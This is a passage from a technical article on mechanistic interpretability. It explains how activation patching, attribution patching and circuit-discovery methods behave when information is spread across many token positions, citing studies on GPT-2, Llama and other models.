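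$$I(i,j \mid B) = R(B \cup \{i,j\}) - R(B \cup \{i\}) - R(B \cup \{j\}) + R(B)$$

| Spread | Shapley value | Pair interaction, no others clean | One other clean | Two others clean | Three others clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Redundant | 20% | −100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Conjunctive | 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% | +100% |
| Majority of three | 20% | 0% | +100% | −100% | 0% |

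Each form has its own pattern of interactions. A positive value means that the pair has an effect that neither position has alone against that background, and a negative value means that either position would have been enough. Under majority spread, the value is positive when the pair supplies the second and third clean copies, and becomes negative when it supplies the third and fourth.

Under majority spread, a researcher who measures the interaction only with all other positions corrupted will find none. Corrupting pairs in the clean run corresponds to the last column, which is also 0. As with single patches, the effect appears only when some of the other positions are clean and others are corrupted.

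There are 19,900 pairs among 200 positions but only 28 among eight groups, so measuring interactions is usually practical only between groups or within one small group. In Khan's data, names and markers are one such pair of groups. At layer 16, their interaction is about −46% if one ignores the descriptions, which recovered almost nothing when patched separately. At layer 12, it is only about −8%.

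### Estimating patches from gradients

Even with groups, the number of passes can be too large. Kramár and colleagues point out that a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, has 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position. Attribution patching, also used to rank attention heads for steering, can estimate the effects of all single patches at once. It multiplies the difference in each activation between the two runs by the activation's gradient, which is how quickly the metric changes with that activation in the corrupted run. This takes two forward passes, one for each prompt, and one backward pass for the gradients. In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda calculates that this is about 30,000 times as fast as patching every attention head and position in GPT-2 XL one by one on a 100-token prompt.

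The estimate assumes that the metric changes linearly from the corrupted activation to the clean one. Within one layer, the estimated effect of patching a group is therefore always the sum of the estimates for its members, with no interactions between them. For this reason, Nanda considers the method badly suited to studying how components combine when patched together.

The error can be large when the threshold is smooth. With the S-shaped version of the majority rule for five copies, patching one copy recovers about 4%, and patching all five recovers 100%. The gradient in the corrupted run is so small that it gives an estimate of only 1.3% per copy and 6.7% for all five.

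When the copies are redundant, the error in the gradient estimate depends on the direction of patching. Suppose $k$ clean copies give a recovery of $1-e^{-3k}$, so one copy gives 95%. The gradient in the corrupted run predicts 300% recovery per copy. In the clean run, all five copies are present and the curve is flat (called saturation), so the gradient predicts almost no loss from corrupting any number of them.

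The approximation is less accurate for large changes. In GPT-2 small, Nanda found it reasonably accurate for the outputs of individual attention heads and most layers, but poor for the full residual stream and the first feed-forward layer. This limits the approximation's use here, because patching a whole position usually means replacing its residual stream vector.

Garg and Beck's experiments suggest a way to check for this problem. They moved the state at the prediction position part or all of the way from its clean value to its corrupted one, and compared the actual change in the logit with the change predicted by the gradient. The prediction was accurate for a quarter step but much less accurate for the full step, where the error was about eight times as large for prompts the model got wrong as for those it got right. Testing a quarter, half and full step on a few positions would show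 whether the gradients are accurate enough to use for the rest.

Kramár and colleagues developed an improved method, AtP\*, that corrects two causes of missed components. One is saturated attention. An attention weight close to 0 or 1 hardly responds to small changes in a query or key, so its gradient is near zero even if the full patch would change the weight a lot. AtP\* computes the new attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for the computation that follows. This takes less compute than two additional forward passes.

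The other cause is cancellation, which happens when a component raises the metric directly but lowers it through later layers. If the direct effect is +10 and the indirect effect is −9, the total is +1. But if the gradient overestimates the indirect effect by 11%, the estimate is about 0, and the component seems irrelevant. AtP\* repeats the backward pass once for each layer, each time ignoring gradients through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the estimates. The effects rarely cancel in every pass. In tests on Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters, both corrections reduced the number of important components that the method missed.

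Neither correction solves the problem of information spread across positions, because AtP\* still estimates the effect of changing one activation while all the others stay the same. If an attention head switches to a different token only when three keys change together, changing any one of them will barely change the attention weights, even when those weights are computed exactly.

Another common variant averages the gradient at several points between the two runs, which reduces errors from saturation. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* used this variant alongside activation patching, and both methods ranked layer 24's attention above that of every other layer. In the example with the S-shaped curve, averaging along the whole path would give each copy its correct share of 20%. Like the Shapley value, this average divides the effect among the copies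 but doesn't show how they combine.

Gradients are therefore most useful for making a shortlist. Kramár and colleagues recommend checking the highest-ranked components with real patches, which removes false alarms. To look for missed components, they patch random subsets of the components left off the shortlist and calculate an upper limit on the largest remaining effect. That limit assumes roughly additive effects, but the same patches can reveal information spread across positions. If random subsets of supposedly irrelevant positions have a large joint effect, but no position in them has a large effect alone, the positions must be interacting.

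When prompts are long and gradients are unreliable, as with patches on the residual stream, Kramár and colleagues suggest patching fixed blocks and splitting only those with large effects. This is fast if effects are additive. Under threshold spread, however, it can discard every block at the first step because no block contains enough copies to produce a large effect. Patching larger groups of blocks before discarding any reduces this risk.

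### Controls for joint patches

Replacing many states disturbs the model more than replacing one, so a large effect does not by itself show that the group carries specific information. A basic control is to patch random sets of the same size. Khan and colleagues used this control with attention heads. When they replaced the outputs of the 40 most influential heads with their averages, the share of answers that followed the misplaced name fell from 75% to 41%. Replacing 40 random heads lowered it only to 70%. But replacing the influential heads also lowered accuracy on the original questions from 90% to 75%, while replacing random heads lowered it only to 89%. Some of the drop in answers that followed the misplaced name therefore comes from general damage, which a random set of unimportant heads would not reveal.

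They had also ranked the heads on two kinds of question and measured the effect on two other kinds, so that chance results in the ranking would not inflate the measured effect. The same precaution applies when choosing sets of positions.

In models that read from left to right, positions before the first difference between the two prompts have identical states in both runs, so patching them changes nothing. If a group of positions is compared with random sets that contain many of these, almost any group will seem important. It is fairer to draw the random positions from after the first difference, and to check that their states differ between the runs by about as much as the group's do.

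Patching in states from an unrelated source prompt tests whether the content of those states matters. Ideally, the unrelated prompt has the same format and a different answer. If the model then gives the unrelated prompt's answer, the patch transfers content. If the model still moves towards the original clean answer, the patch is probably doing something more general, such as removing a competing signal.

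The choice of source can also change where information seems to be. In *Believing Is Seeing*, the effect in Gemma-3-12B moved from the image tokens to the answer position 69% of the way through the model when the source was a second, matched picture, and 59% of the way through when it was a grey copy. Among eight architectures, Llama-3.2 showed this shift earliest with the grey source but fifth earliest with matched pictures. A grey picture mainly removes information, while a matched picture supplies evidence for another answer, so the two experiments measure somewhat different things.

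Shuffling the source states among the group's positions tests whether each state has to be in its own place, but only if the original patch works. When Cheng and Zhang shuffled the states for capitalizing, transfer fell from 95% to 55%, which suggests that place matters but is not essential. They found no transfer after shuffling states for three other pairs of tasks, but those pairs had reached at most 10% with correctly placed states.

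Prompts of unequal length need attention before any of these tests. Khan and colleagues patched only names that had the same number of tokens in both runs, which was true for 86% of the options. Some names therefore stayed corrupted, which probably explains why patching names, markers and descriptions together recovered only 89% at layer 12. Garg and Beck damaged prompts in four ways, but for patching they used only replaced and misspelled words, because deleting words or inserting sentences shifts all later positions. Their patching results may therefore not apply to deletions. Reporting how many positions or prompts had no counterpart lets readers judge how much these exclusions could affect the results.

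Two quick checks can catch most alignment errors. Patching a run with its own states must change nothing, as Khan and colleagues confirmed. Patching every position of the residual stream from the other run must give 100% recovery at every layer. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* reports recovery of about 100% at every layer and takes this as a sign of a highly distributed representation. This recovery suggests that the patching code works, but it would also occur if one position held all the information.

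### One test case or sixty-four

The TabPFN study also shows how a change in the output can look like information spread across positions. With one test case, the position that gave full recovery was the test case's own. With 64 test cases, no position gave a usable value, which the researchers attributed to distributed computation.

The sequence has 264 positions plus one for each test case, so a run with 64 cases has 64 case-specific positions. The researchers explain that the signal is an average over the cases. If each prediction depends on its own position, as in the run with one case, fully restoring one prediction closes only about 1/64 (1.6%) of the average gap. The result could then come from averaging many localized computations. Scoring each prediction separately, or patching all 64 positions together, would test this.

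The small gap between the clean and corrupted runs is a separate problem, which the paper mentions. In another experiment, the researchers replaced some input values at random, which raised some predictions and lowered others. The average gap was about −0.05, compared with −1.81 when they shifted ten inputs by a fixed amount. Recovery percentages calculated from the smaller gap changed with the random seed, so the researchers discarded them.

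The same caution was not applied to the run with 64 cases. An average gap near zero can mean that the corruption did almost nothing, or that it had large effects in opposite directions that cancelled out. Calculating the gap for each case distinguishes the two. If the individual gaps are large, researchers can measure recovery case by case. If they are also small, the experiment needs a stronger corruption to show where the information is.

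## What a circuit claim means when no position is decisive

Researchers often use patching experiments to make claims about a circuit, the part of a model that carries out a behaviour. The claim is simple when one position is decisive, because the circuit has to run through that position. When the information is spread across many positions, several different circuits can pass the same test, so the claim means little until the researcher says which tests the circuit has passed.

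### Three tests for a circuit

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, proposed three tests while studying how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They found a circuit of 26 attention heads. Some detect that "John" occurs twice. Others use this to keep the last token from attending to "John". A third group, called name movers, then copies the remaining name into the prediction. Each head belongs to the circuit only at certain token positions, so the circuit contains 1.1% of all head-position pairs.

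To run the circuit by itself, they replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with that head's average output over similar sentences that contain three unrelated names. The average keeps information about grammar but removes information about which name is repeated. Replacing the outputs with zeros gave noisier results, perhaps because later parts of the model rely on the usual average.

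Let $F(C)$ be the average logit difference between the two names when only circuit $C$ is intact, and $F(M)$ the same for the full model $M$. The backslash below means "without".

- **Faithfulness:** $|F(M) - F(C)|$ should be small, so that the circuit does the task about as well as the model.
- **Completeness:** $|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$ should be small for every subset $K$ of the circuit, so that the same damage has the same effect on the circuit and the model.
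- **Minimality:** for every component $v$ in the circuit, there should be some set $K$ of other components such that removing $v$ after $K$ makes a large difference.

The full model's average logit difference was 3.56, and the circuit's was 0.46 lower, which is a faithfulness of 87%.

### Faithful and minimal, but incomplete

Suppose positions A and B hold the same fact, and either one is enough for the model to answer correctly. A circuit that contains only A passes two of the three tests.

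| Circuit | Faithfulness | Minimality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Passes with 100% | Passes, since removing A leaves 0% | Fails, since without A the circuit scores 0% and the model 100% |
| B | Passes with 100% | Passes, since removing B leaves 0% | Fails in the same way |
| A and B | Passes with 100% | Passes, since each matters once the other is gone | Passes |

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) analyses the same example and proves that faithfulness cannot be used to choose between A and B. Preferring smaller circuits doesn't help either, because A and B are interchangeable. Intervening on single components does help, because the model still answers correctly if a researcher corrupts only A or only B. A circuit with only A wrongly predicts that corrupting A destroys the answer, and one with only B makes the same error about B. Only the circuit with both positions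 predicts both results.

With five copies and a majority rule, any three positions form a faithful and minimal circuit, so there are ten such circuits. Removing one of a circuit's three positions shows that it is incomplete, because the circuit is left with two copies while the model still has four. A circuit of four positions passes this test, since its three remaining copies are still a majority. It fails only when the researcher removes two of its positions at once. A completeness test that removes one component at a time therefore has the same weakness as patching one position at a time.

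Additive spread is easier to handle. If five positions contribute equally, a circuit that leaves one out has a faithfulness of only 80%, so the omission is visible without further tests. But if a researcher accepts 80% as good enough, five different circuits meet the cutoff equally well, each leaving out a different position.

A full completeness test is rarely possible, since even 26 heads have 67 million subsets. Wang and colleagues tested random subsets and whole classes of heads, and the circuit passed. They then searched greedily for the most damaging subsets and found some for which the circuit and the model differed by up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. These subsets contained heads from several classes and usually had no recognizable meaning.

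They also tested a simpler circuit without some of the heads. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the model's, a better faithfulness score than the full circuit's, but it was a worse explanation of the model. Removing random subsets or whole classes of heads was enough to show that it was incomplete.

### Self-repair

Some of the heads missing from the simpler circuit are backups. When Wang and colleagues disabled all the name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads began to copy the name. The researchers selected eight of these heads as backup name movers. The 5% drop alone would make the name movers look almost irrelevant, although they are the main heads that write the answer in a normal run.

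One suspected cause of the backups is dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network. But in *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found attention layers that compensate for one another even in models trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause.

*Copy Suppression* (2023) describes two ways in which GPT-2 small repairs itself on these sentences. Backup heads attend more to the right name once the name movers stop supplying it. Negative heads normally lower the logit of a name that the model is already about to predict. Without the name movers, they have less to suppress, so they lower the right name's logit by less. This second kind of repair doesn't require any component to take over the lost function.

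Researchers measure self-repair by comparing a head's direct effect, which is what its output adds straight to the logits, with the change in the logits when the head is removed. If a head directly adds 2.0 to the logit difference and removing it lowers the difference by only 0.5, later components have compensated for 1.5, or 75%. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) made this comparison for every head in Pythia-1B on a million tokens of ordinary text. It found self-repair for many heads in the later layers, so the effect is not limited to sentences about John and Mary. The repair was imperfect, and removing these heads still caused a small but noticeable change.

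Noising a token position can trigger the same compensation. A loss of 5% could mean that the position contributes little, or that it contributes a lot but the model compensates when it is noised. As with preemption, holding later components at their clean values shows what the position contributes in a normal run, while letting them change shows how much the model depends on it. A report that a position is unimportant should specify whether this refers to its contribution or to the model's dependence on it.

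### Keeping positions apart

Wang and colleagues found their circuit by hand. Automatic methods usually give each connection between components a single score for the whole prompt, and include it either at every position or at none. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* that this causes two kinds of error.

Scores can cancel when the method adds them across positions. A connection that scores +100 at one position and −100 at another has a total of zero, so the method discards it. On the John and Mary sentences, Haklay and colleagues ranked the connections in GPT-2 small with and without such cancellation. The two lists of the top 1% differed by 17%, whereas lists made with the same ranking method from different samples of prompts differed by only 4%.

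The other error is to overestimate a connection whose small effects add up across many positions. It can outrank a connection with a large effect at a single position, and the circuit then includes it even at positions where it does nothing. The top lists ranked by total effect and by effect at the strongest position differed by about 17%.

Cancellation is clearly a mistake, but what Haklay and colleagues call overestimation may not be. Additive spread produces small effects at many positions. If a connection contributes 1 at each of 20 positions, its total effect is 20, and it probably matters more to the behaviour than one that contributes 3 at a single position. A method that scores each position separately would include the second connection first and might never include the first connection at any of its 20 positions.

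Their own method, position-aware edge attribution patching, works as follows.

1. For a connection within one position, estimate the effect of patching it from a gradient, as in ordinary attribution patching.
2. For a connection between positions, take a head at position $i$ that reads from position $j$. Replace the value or the key at $j$, or the query at $i$, with its counterpart from the corrupted run. Recompute the head's output exactly, including the attention weights, and estimate the effect on the metric $M$ as

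$$(z^* - z) \cdot \nabla_z M$$

   where $z$ and $z^*$ are the head's outputs before and after the replacement.

3. Build the circuit backwards. Start from the logits at the last position, and keep adding the connection with the largest absolute score that leads into a part already included.
4. Remove any part that has no path from the input tokens.

To average the scores over prompts of different lengths, Haklay and colleagues group tokens by role, as Khan and colleagues did. They divide every prompt into labelled spans that occur in the same order, a division they call a schema. In "The war lasted from 1453 to 14", the word "war" is the subject, and in another prompt the subject could be "Black Plague". Each span counts as one position in a simplified graph, and the score of a connection $e$ between two spans is

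$$g(e) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\;\sum_{e' \in f_x(e)} g_x(e')$$

where $D$ is the set of prompts, $g_x$ gives the scores of individual connections in prompt $x$, and $f_x(e)$ contains all connections between a token in one span and a token in the other. To test the circuit on a real prompt, they convert each connection between spans back into all of these token-level connections.

They tried this on three tasks: the John and Mary sentences in GPT-2 small and Llama-3-8B, completing a year so that a war ends after it began in GPT-2 small, and a test of gender bias in Llama-3-8B. For each task, they used 500 prompts to find circuits and another 500 to test them. They mainly measured how often the circuit and the full model had the same most likely next token.

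In all cases, the position-aware circuits reached high agreement at much smaller sizes than circuits that ignore position. On the task about years, they needed orders of magnitude fewer connections. The position-aware circuits are small parts of very large graphs. A John and Mary sentence has about 590,000 connections in GPT-2 small and 26 million in Llama. Some of the difference in circuit size follows from the definition. A prompt about years has twelve tokens, so a circuit that ignores position must include a connection at all twelve even if it matters at only one.

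The bias task also shows that a partial circuit can behave differently from the model it comes from. Haklay and colleagues kept only prompts on which Llama gave the wrong profession because of a gender stereotype. Small circuits often gave the right profession, and larger ones increasingly reproduced the error. A researcher who examined only one small circuit could have wrongly concluded that the model lacked the bias.

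### What a labelled span hides

Spans let researchers combine prompts of different lengths, but inside each span they bring back the problems that position-aware scoring is meant to solve. Opposite effects at two tokens in a span still cancel. If the circuit includes a span, it includes all the span's tokens, even those that have no effect. A span of 20 tokens gets the same score whether one token contributes the whole effect or each contributes a twentieth of it.

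The choice of spans affected the results on the task about years. Haklay and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write some of the schemas. Without further guidance, it put all four digits of the starting year into one span. Human-written schemas separated the first two digits from the last two, which the answer must exceed. Claude's schemas did the same when it was also told which tokens most influenced the model under study. Small circuits built on the undivided year were less faithful than those built on the divided year, but larger ones were eventually more faithful.

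Word order causes a similar problem. Some sentences name Mary first and others name John first, and one schema can cover both orders only if the two names share a span. Haklay and colleagues note that this would mix the signals from the two names, so they treated the two orders as separate datasets.

A circuit built from spans therefore can't show whether information is spread within a span. The scores are gradient estimates, so they also miss thresholds and redundancy among the span's tokens. After finding the circuit, a researcher could investigate this by noising random subsets of tokens within one span while leaving the rest of the circuit intact. If noising most subsets does little harm but removing the whole span destroys the behaviour, the tokens are probably redundant or share a threshold.

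### How MIB scores circuits

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, introduced a benchmark for comparing methods of circuit discovery. It defines faithfulness as

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is a logit difference, $N$ is the full network and $\varnothing$ is the network with every component ablated. This is the recovery formula with the fully ablated network as the corrupted run.

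To score a method, MIB has it produce circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the network, and plots their faithfulness against size. The area under this curve is the circuit performance ratio (CPR), where higher is better. The area between the curve and a constant faithfulness of 1 is the circuit-model distance (CMD), where zero is best. If a circuit leaves out the negative heads and outperforms the full model, its faithfulness exceeds 1, which improves the CPR but worsens the CMD. The CPR therefore measures how well a method finds the components that help with a task, while the CMD measures how well it explains everything the model does on that task.

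Neither score depends much on token position, because MIB's circuits typically consist of whole heads and feed-forward layers, such as "attention head 10 at layer 12", with no position specified. The scores therefore don't distinguish a method that finds the one position where a head matters from a method that wrongly assumes the head matters everywhere.

Even if the benchmark counted positions separately, the gain would barely change the scores. The area is computed with circuit size on a linear scale, so circuits below 1% of the network determine only about 1% of the score. Suppose one method reaches full faithfulness with 0.1% of the connections, and another has zero faithfulness until it includes 2%. Their CPRs would be about 0.999 and 0.985, although the first circuit is twenty times smaller. Such differences would affect the score more on a logarithmic scale.

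### Patches that open a dormant pathway

A patch can also change the output in a way that the model never uses by itself. Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, describe how this happens when a researcher patches along one direction in a state instead of replacing the whole state. If $v$ is a direction of length one, patching from run A into run B gives

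$$x_B' = x_B + (x_A \cdot v - x_B \cdot v)\,v$$

Suppose a state has two coordinates, and later layers read only the second. The state is (1, 0) in run A and (−1, 0) in run B. Patching run A's component along the diagonal, $v = (1,1)/\sqrt{2}$, into run B changes run B's state to (0, 1). The output changes because the second coordinate is now 1, although it was 0 in both runs and so carried no information. Makelov and colleagues call the second coordinate a dormant pathway. Replacing run B's whole state with run A's would give (1, 0) and leave the output unchanged.

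They found this pattern in GPT-2 small on the John and Mary sentences. They used distributed alignment search, as Tigges and colleagues did for sentiment, to find directions that encode which name comes first. A drop of 100% in the table means the model no longer prefers either name.

| Patched at the last token | Drop in logit difference | Answers reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in a feed-forward layer's activations | 46.7% | 4.2% |
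| The same, without the part that has no effect | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| All of the feed-forward layer's activations | −8% | 0% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the part that the name movers ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole residual stream state | 123.6% | 54.8% |

Patching the direction in the feed-forward layer has a clear effect, but patching the whole layer has none, which suggests a dormant pathway. The direction in the residual stream passes both checks. Makelov and colleagues found the same kind of pathway for facts in GPT-2 XL, where patching one direction in a feed-forward layer could change the recalled fact but patching the layer's full activation had a negligible effect.

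They also prove that each such patch corresponds to an edit of the layer's weights like those made by ROME. This could explain why Hase and colleagues could edit facts in layers where tracing had found little effect. An edit may work by activating a dormant pathway in a layer that doesn't store the fact.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling such cases illusions. (Atticus Geiger is an author of both papers.) They consider a tiny network that copies its input $x$ into the hidden state $(x, 0, x)$ and outputs twice the second number plus the third. Makelov and colleagues' test would remove the part of the third number's direction that has no effect on the output, and only 20% of the patch's effect would remain. Patching from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1 should give an output of 5, but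 after this removal it gives 1.8, so the test would reject a direction that clearly carries the signal.

In their reply, Wu and colleagues also call the evidence from GPT-2 small weak, because the direction in the feed-forward layer reversed at most 4.2% of answers. They see rates of around 85% in their own work and interpret 4% as a failure to find any relevant structure.

The tiny network example shows that removing the ineffective part of a direction is not a reliable test by itself. But it doesn't explain the other contrast in the table. Patching the entire hidden state gives the full effect in the tiny network, whereas patching the entire feed-forward activation in GPT-2 small had no such effect. The low rate of reversed answers is a fair criticism of the result on names, but it applies less to the facts, where the patches did change answers. So a researcher should be suspicious when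 patching a direction has a strong effect but patching the whole component that contains it does not, whatever one calls this.

### Whether patching many positions adds to the risk

Makelov and colleagues patched one position at a time, so their results don't show what happens when many are patched together. That probably depends on whether the researcher replaces whole states or searches for directions within them.

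Replacing whole states avoids the mixture of directions that caused the problem, because the new state at each position occurs in the source run. Makelov and colleagues also recommend the residual stream because, at a given position and layer, no information from earlier layers can bypass it. Information can still bypass it through other positions, but patching all positions together prevents this. The model then repeats the source run, so the patch cannot activate a dormant pathway.

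Patching some positions but not all combines states from two runs that may never occur together in normal text. Suppose a later head compares the name at one position with its repetition at another and responds if they differ. The names match in every normal prompt of the experiment, so the response stays dormant. Patching only one of the two positions would trigger it, while patching neither or both would not. Adding positions can therefore raise the risk of triggering a dormant response before lowering it. As with directions, a warning sign is a set of positions that has a large effect while a larger set containing it has almost none, although a position that counteracts the answer could produce the same pattern.

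Searching for directions at many positions is riskier. Makelov and colleagues found signs that dormant pathways are most common when the search overfits a small dataset. In GPT-2 small's residual stream, a direction at one position has 768 numbers, while separate directions at 20 positions have 15,360 in total, which makes an artificial solution much easier to find. Using the same direction at every position, or testing on prompts with new names and templates, would limit this risk.

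### Removing one direction is not enough

Removing a direction can mislead in the opposite way. Researchers commonly train a probe, delete the direction it found, and check whether the model can still do its task. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows that this deletion often fails to remove the information. A new probe trained on the altered states was as accurate as the old one. For example, accuracy was 100% before and after deletion in one small transformer, and 98.7% before and 98.8% after in another model.

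The reason is redundancy within the state. If a vector contains the same bit twice, as $(y, y)$, and the first probe reads the first copy, deleting that copy leaves $(0, y)$, and a new probe can still read the bit from the second. The model fails after this deletion if it uses the first copy and is unaffected if it uses the second, so neither result shows whether it needs the bit.

Jiang therefore deleted directions one at a time, training a new probe after each deletion, until no linear probe beat chance or the number of directions reached a limit. The models were small, with states of 128 numbers. Deleting a single direction had lowered accuracy by at most 4.9% on two tasks, tracking whether a string has had an odd number of ones so far and combining permutations. Deleting the whole set removed 78% to 98% of the above-chance accuracy in nine of ten combinations of task and model. Deleting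 random sets of the same size removed at most 3.9%.

This test also has limits. The sets often contained close to 100 of the 128 directions, and on a third task, counting open brackets, deleting that many random directions was enough to do severe damage. Information can also survive in a form that no linear probe can detect. In one run on odd and even counts, a new probe performed at chance after 23 deletions, but the model solved the task as well as before.

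Activation patching avoids this problem at the patched position because it replaces the whole state, but copies of the information can remain at other positions. If noising a group of tokens has little effect, the behaviour may not depend on the information, or the model may read it from other positions. Training a new probe on the remaining positions would help distinguish these cases. If the probe can't find the information and the behaviour persists, the behaviour probably doesn't depend on the information in a form the probe can detect. If the probe still finds it, the experiment shows only that the behaviour doesn't depend on the noised tokens.

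### Several circuits for one behaviour

Redundancy is one reason several circuits can explain a behaviour equally well, but the problem is more general. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examined networks small enough to test every candidate explanation. Several circuits reproduced a network's behaviour without error. A single circuit also allowed several interpretations, and several algorithms matched the network's internal states perfectly under intervention.

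In larger models, the choice of prompts matters. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites evidence that different sentence templates for the John and Mary task lead to systematically different circuits, which fall into families. It also cites work finding that several pathways in Llama-2 7B write the answer in parallel as the model writes out its reasoning.

Circuits that look different can carry out the same computation, as in earlier work that *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) mentions. The paper tested whether this was true of its own circuits, which resulted from different but defensible choices in the analysis, and found that they were not functionally interchangeable. The overlap between two circuits is therefore a poor measure of agreement. Applying the same interventions to both and comparing their predictions is more informative.

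Whether alternatives exist also depends on how hard it is to change the answer. In Yavuz's experiments with groups of twelve neurons, two groups with no neuron in common could each reverse the answer in 13 of 15 cases where the model's preference was weak (a logit difference below 4), but in only 4 of 13 where it was stronger. Yavuz chose the cutoff after seeing some of the data, but we would expect a pattern like this if the effects are nearly additive. In that case, two separate groups can each reverse an answer only if their combined effect is at least twice the model's original preference.

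The type of ablation can matter even more than the choice of group. In another test, Yavuz selected twelve neurons in Qwen3-0.6B that affect questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had no effect. Replacing their values with those from other questions about capitals changed almost nothing, because their activations were nearly the same for every question. The model's preference depends partly on these neurons being active, but they don't seem to carry the answer. They would therefore be included in a circuit found by zeroing but not in one found by swapping activations between matched prompts.

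### Four claims and the evidence for each

These results suggest stating separately what an experiment has established about a group of positions. The claims below become stronger from top to bottom.

| Claim about a group of positions | Evidence it needs | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The information is readable here | A probe that works on new prompts, including ones without surface clues such as vocabulary | Whether the model uses it |
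| The group is sufficient | Denoising the group restores most of the gap, while random groups of the same size and states from unrelated prompts do not | Whether other groups would work as well |
| The group is necessary | Noising the group with states from matched prompts removes most of the behaviour, while noising random groups does not | Which of its members matter |
| The group is the only route | The group is sufficient, and noising any one of its members removes the behaviour | Whether this holds at other layers and for other prompts |

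A group of positions can be both sufficient and necessary without being the only route. In the earlier example of five copies under majority spread, denoising any three positions restores the answer, and noising the same three destroys it because only two clean copies remain. All ten groups of three are therefore both sufficient and necessary. But noising only one member of a group leaves four clean copies, and the model still answers correctly, so no group is the only route.

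The last row's test works because if the behaviour disappears whenever a position is corrupted, every group that restores the behaviour must include that position. If this is true of every position in a group, any other group that restores the behaviour must contain that whole group. The argument assumes that adding clean positions never makes the answer worse, but negative heads and similar components can violate this assumption.

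Only conjunctive spread can pass this test with more than one position. In redundant and threshold spread, no group of positions is the only route, unless every copy is needed to reach the threshold. In additive spread, each position contributes a share, and reporting the shares is more accurate than calling any group the route.
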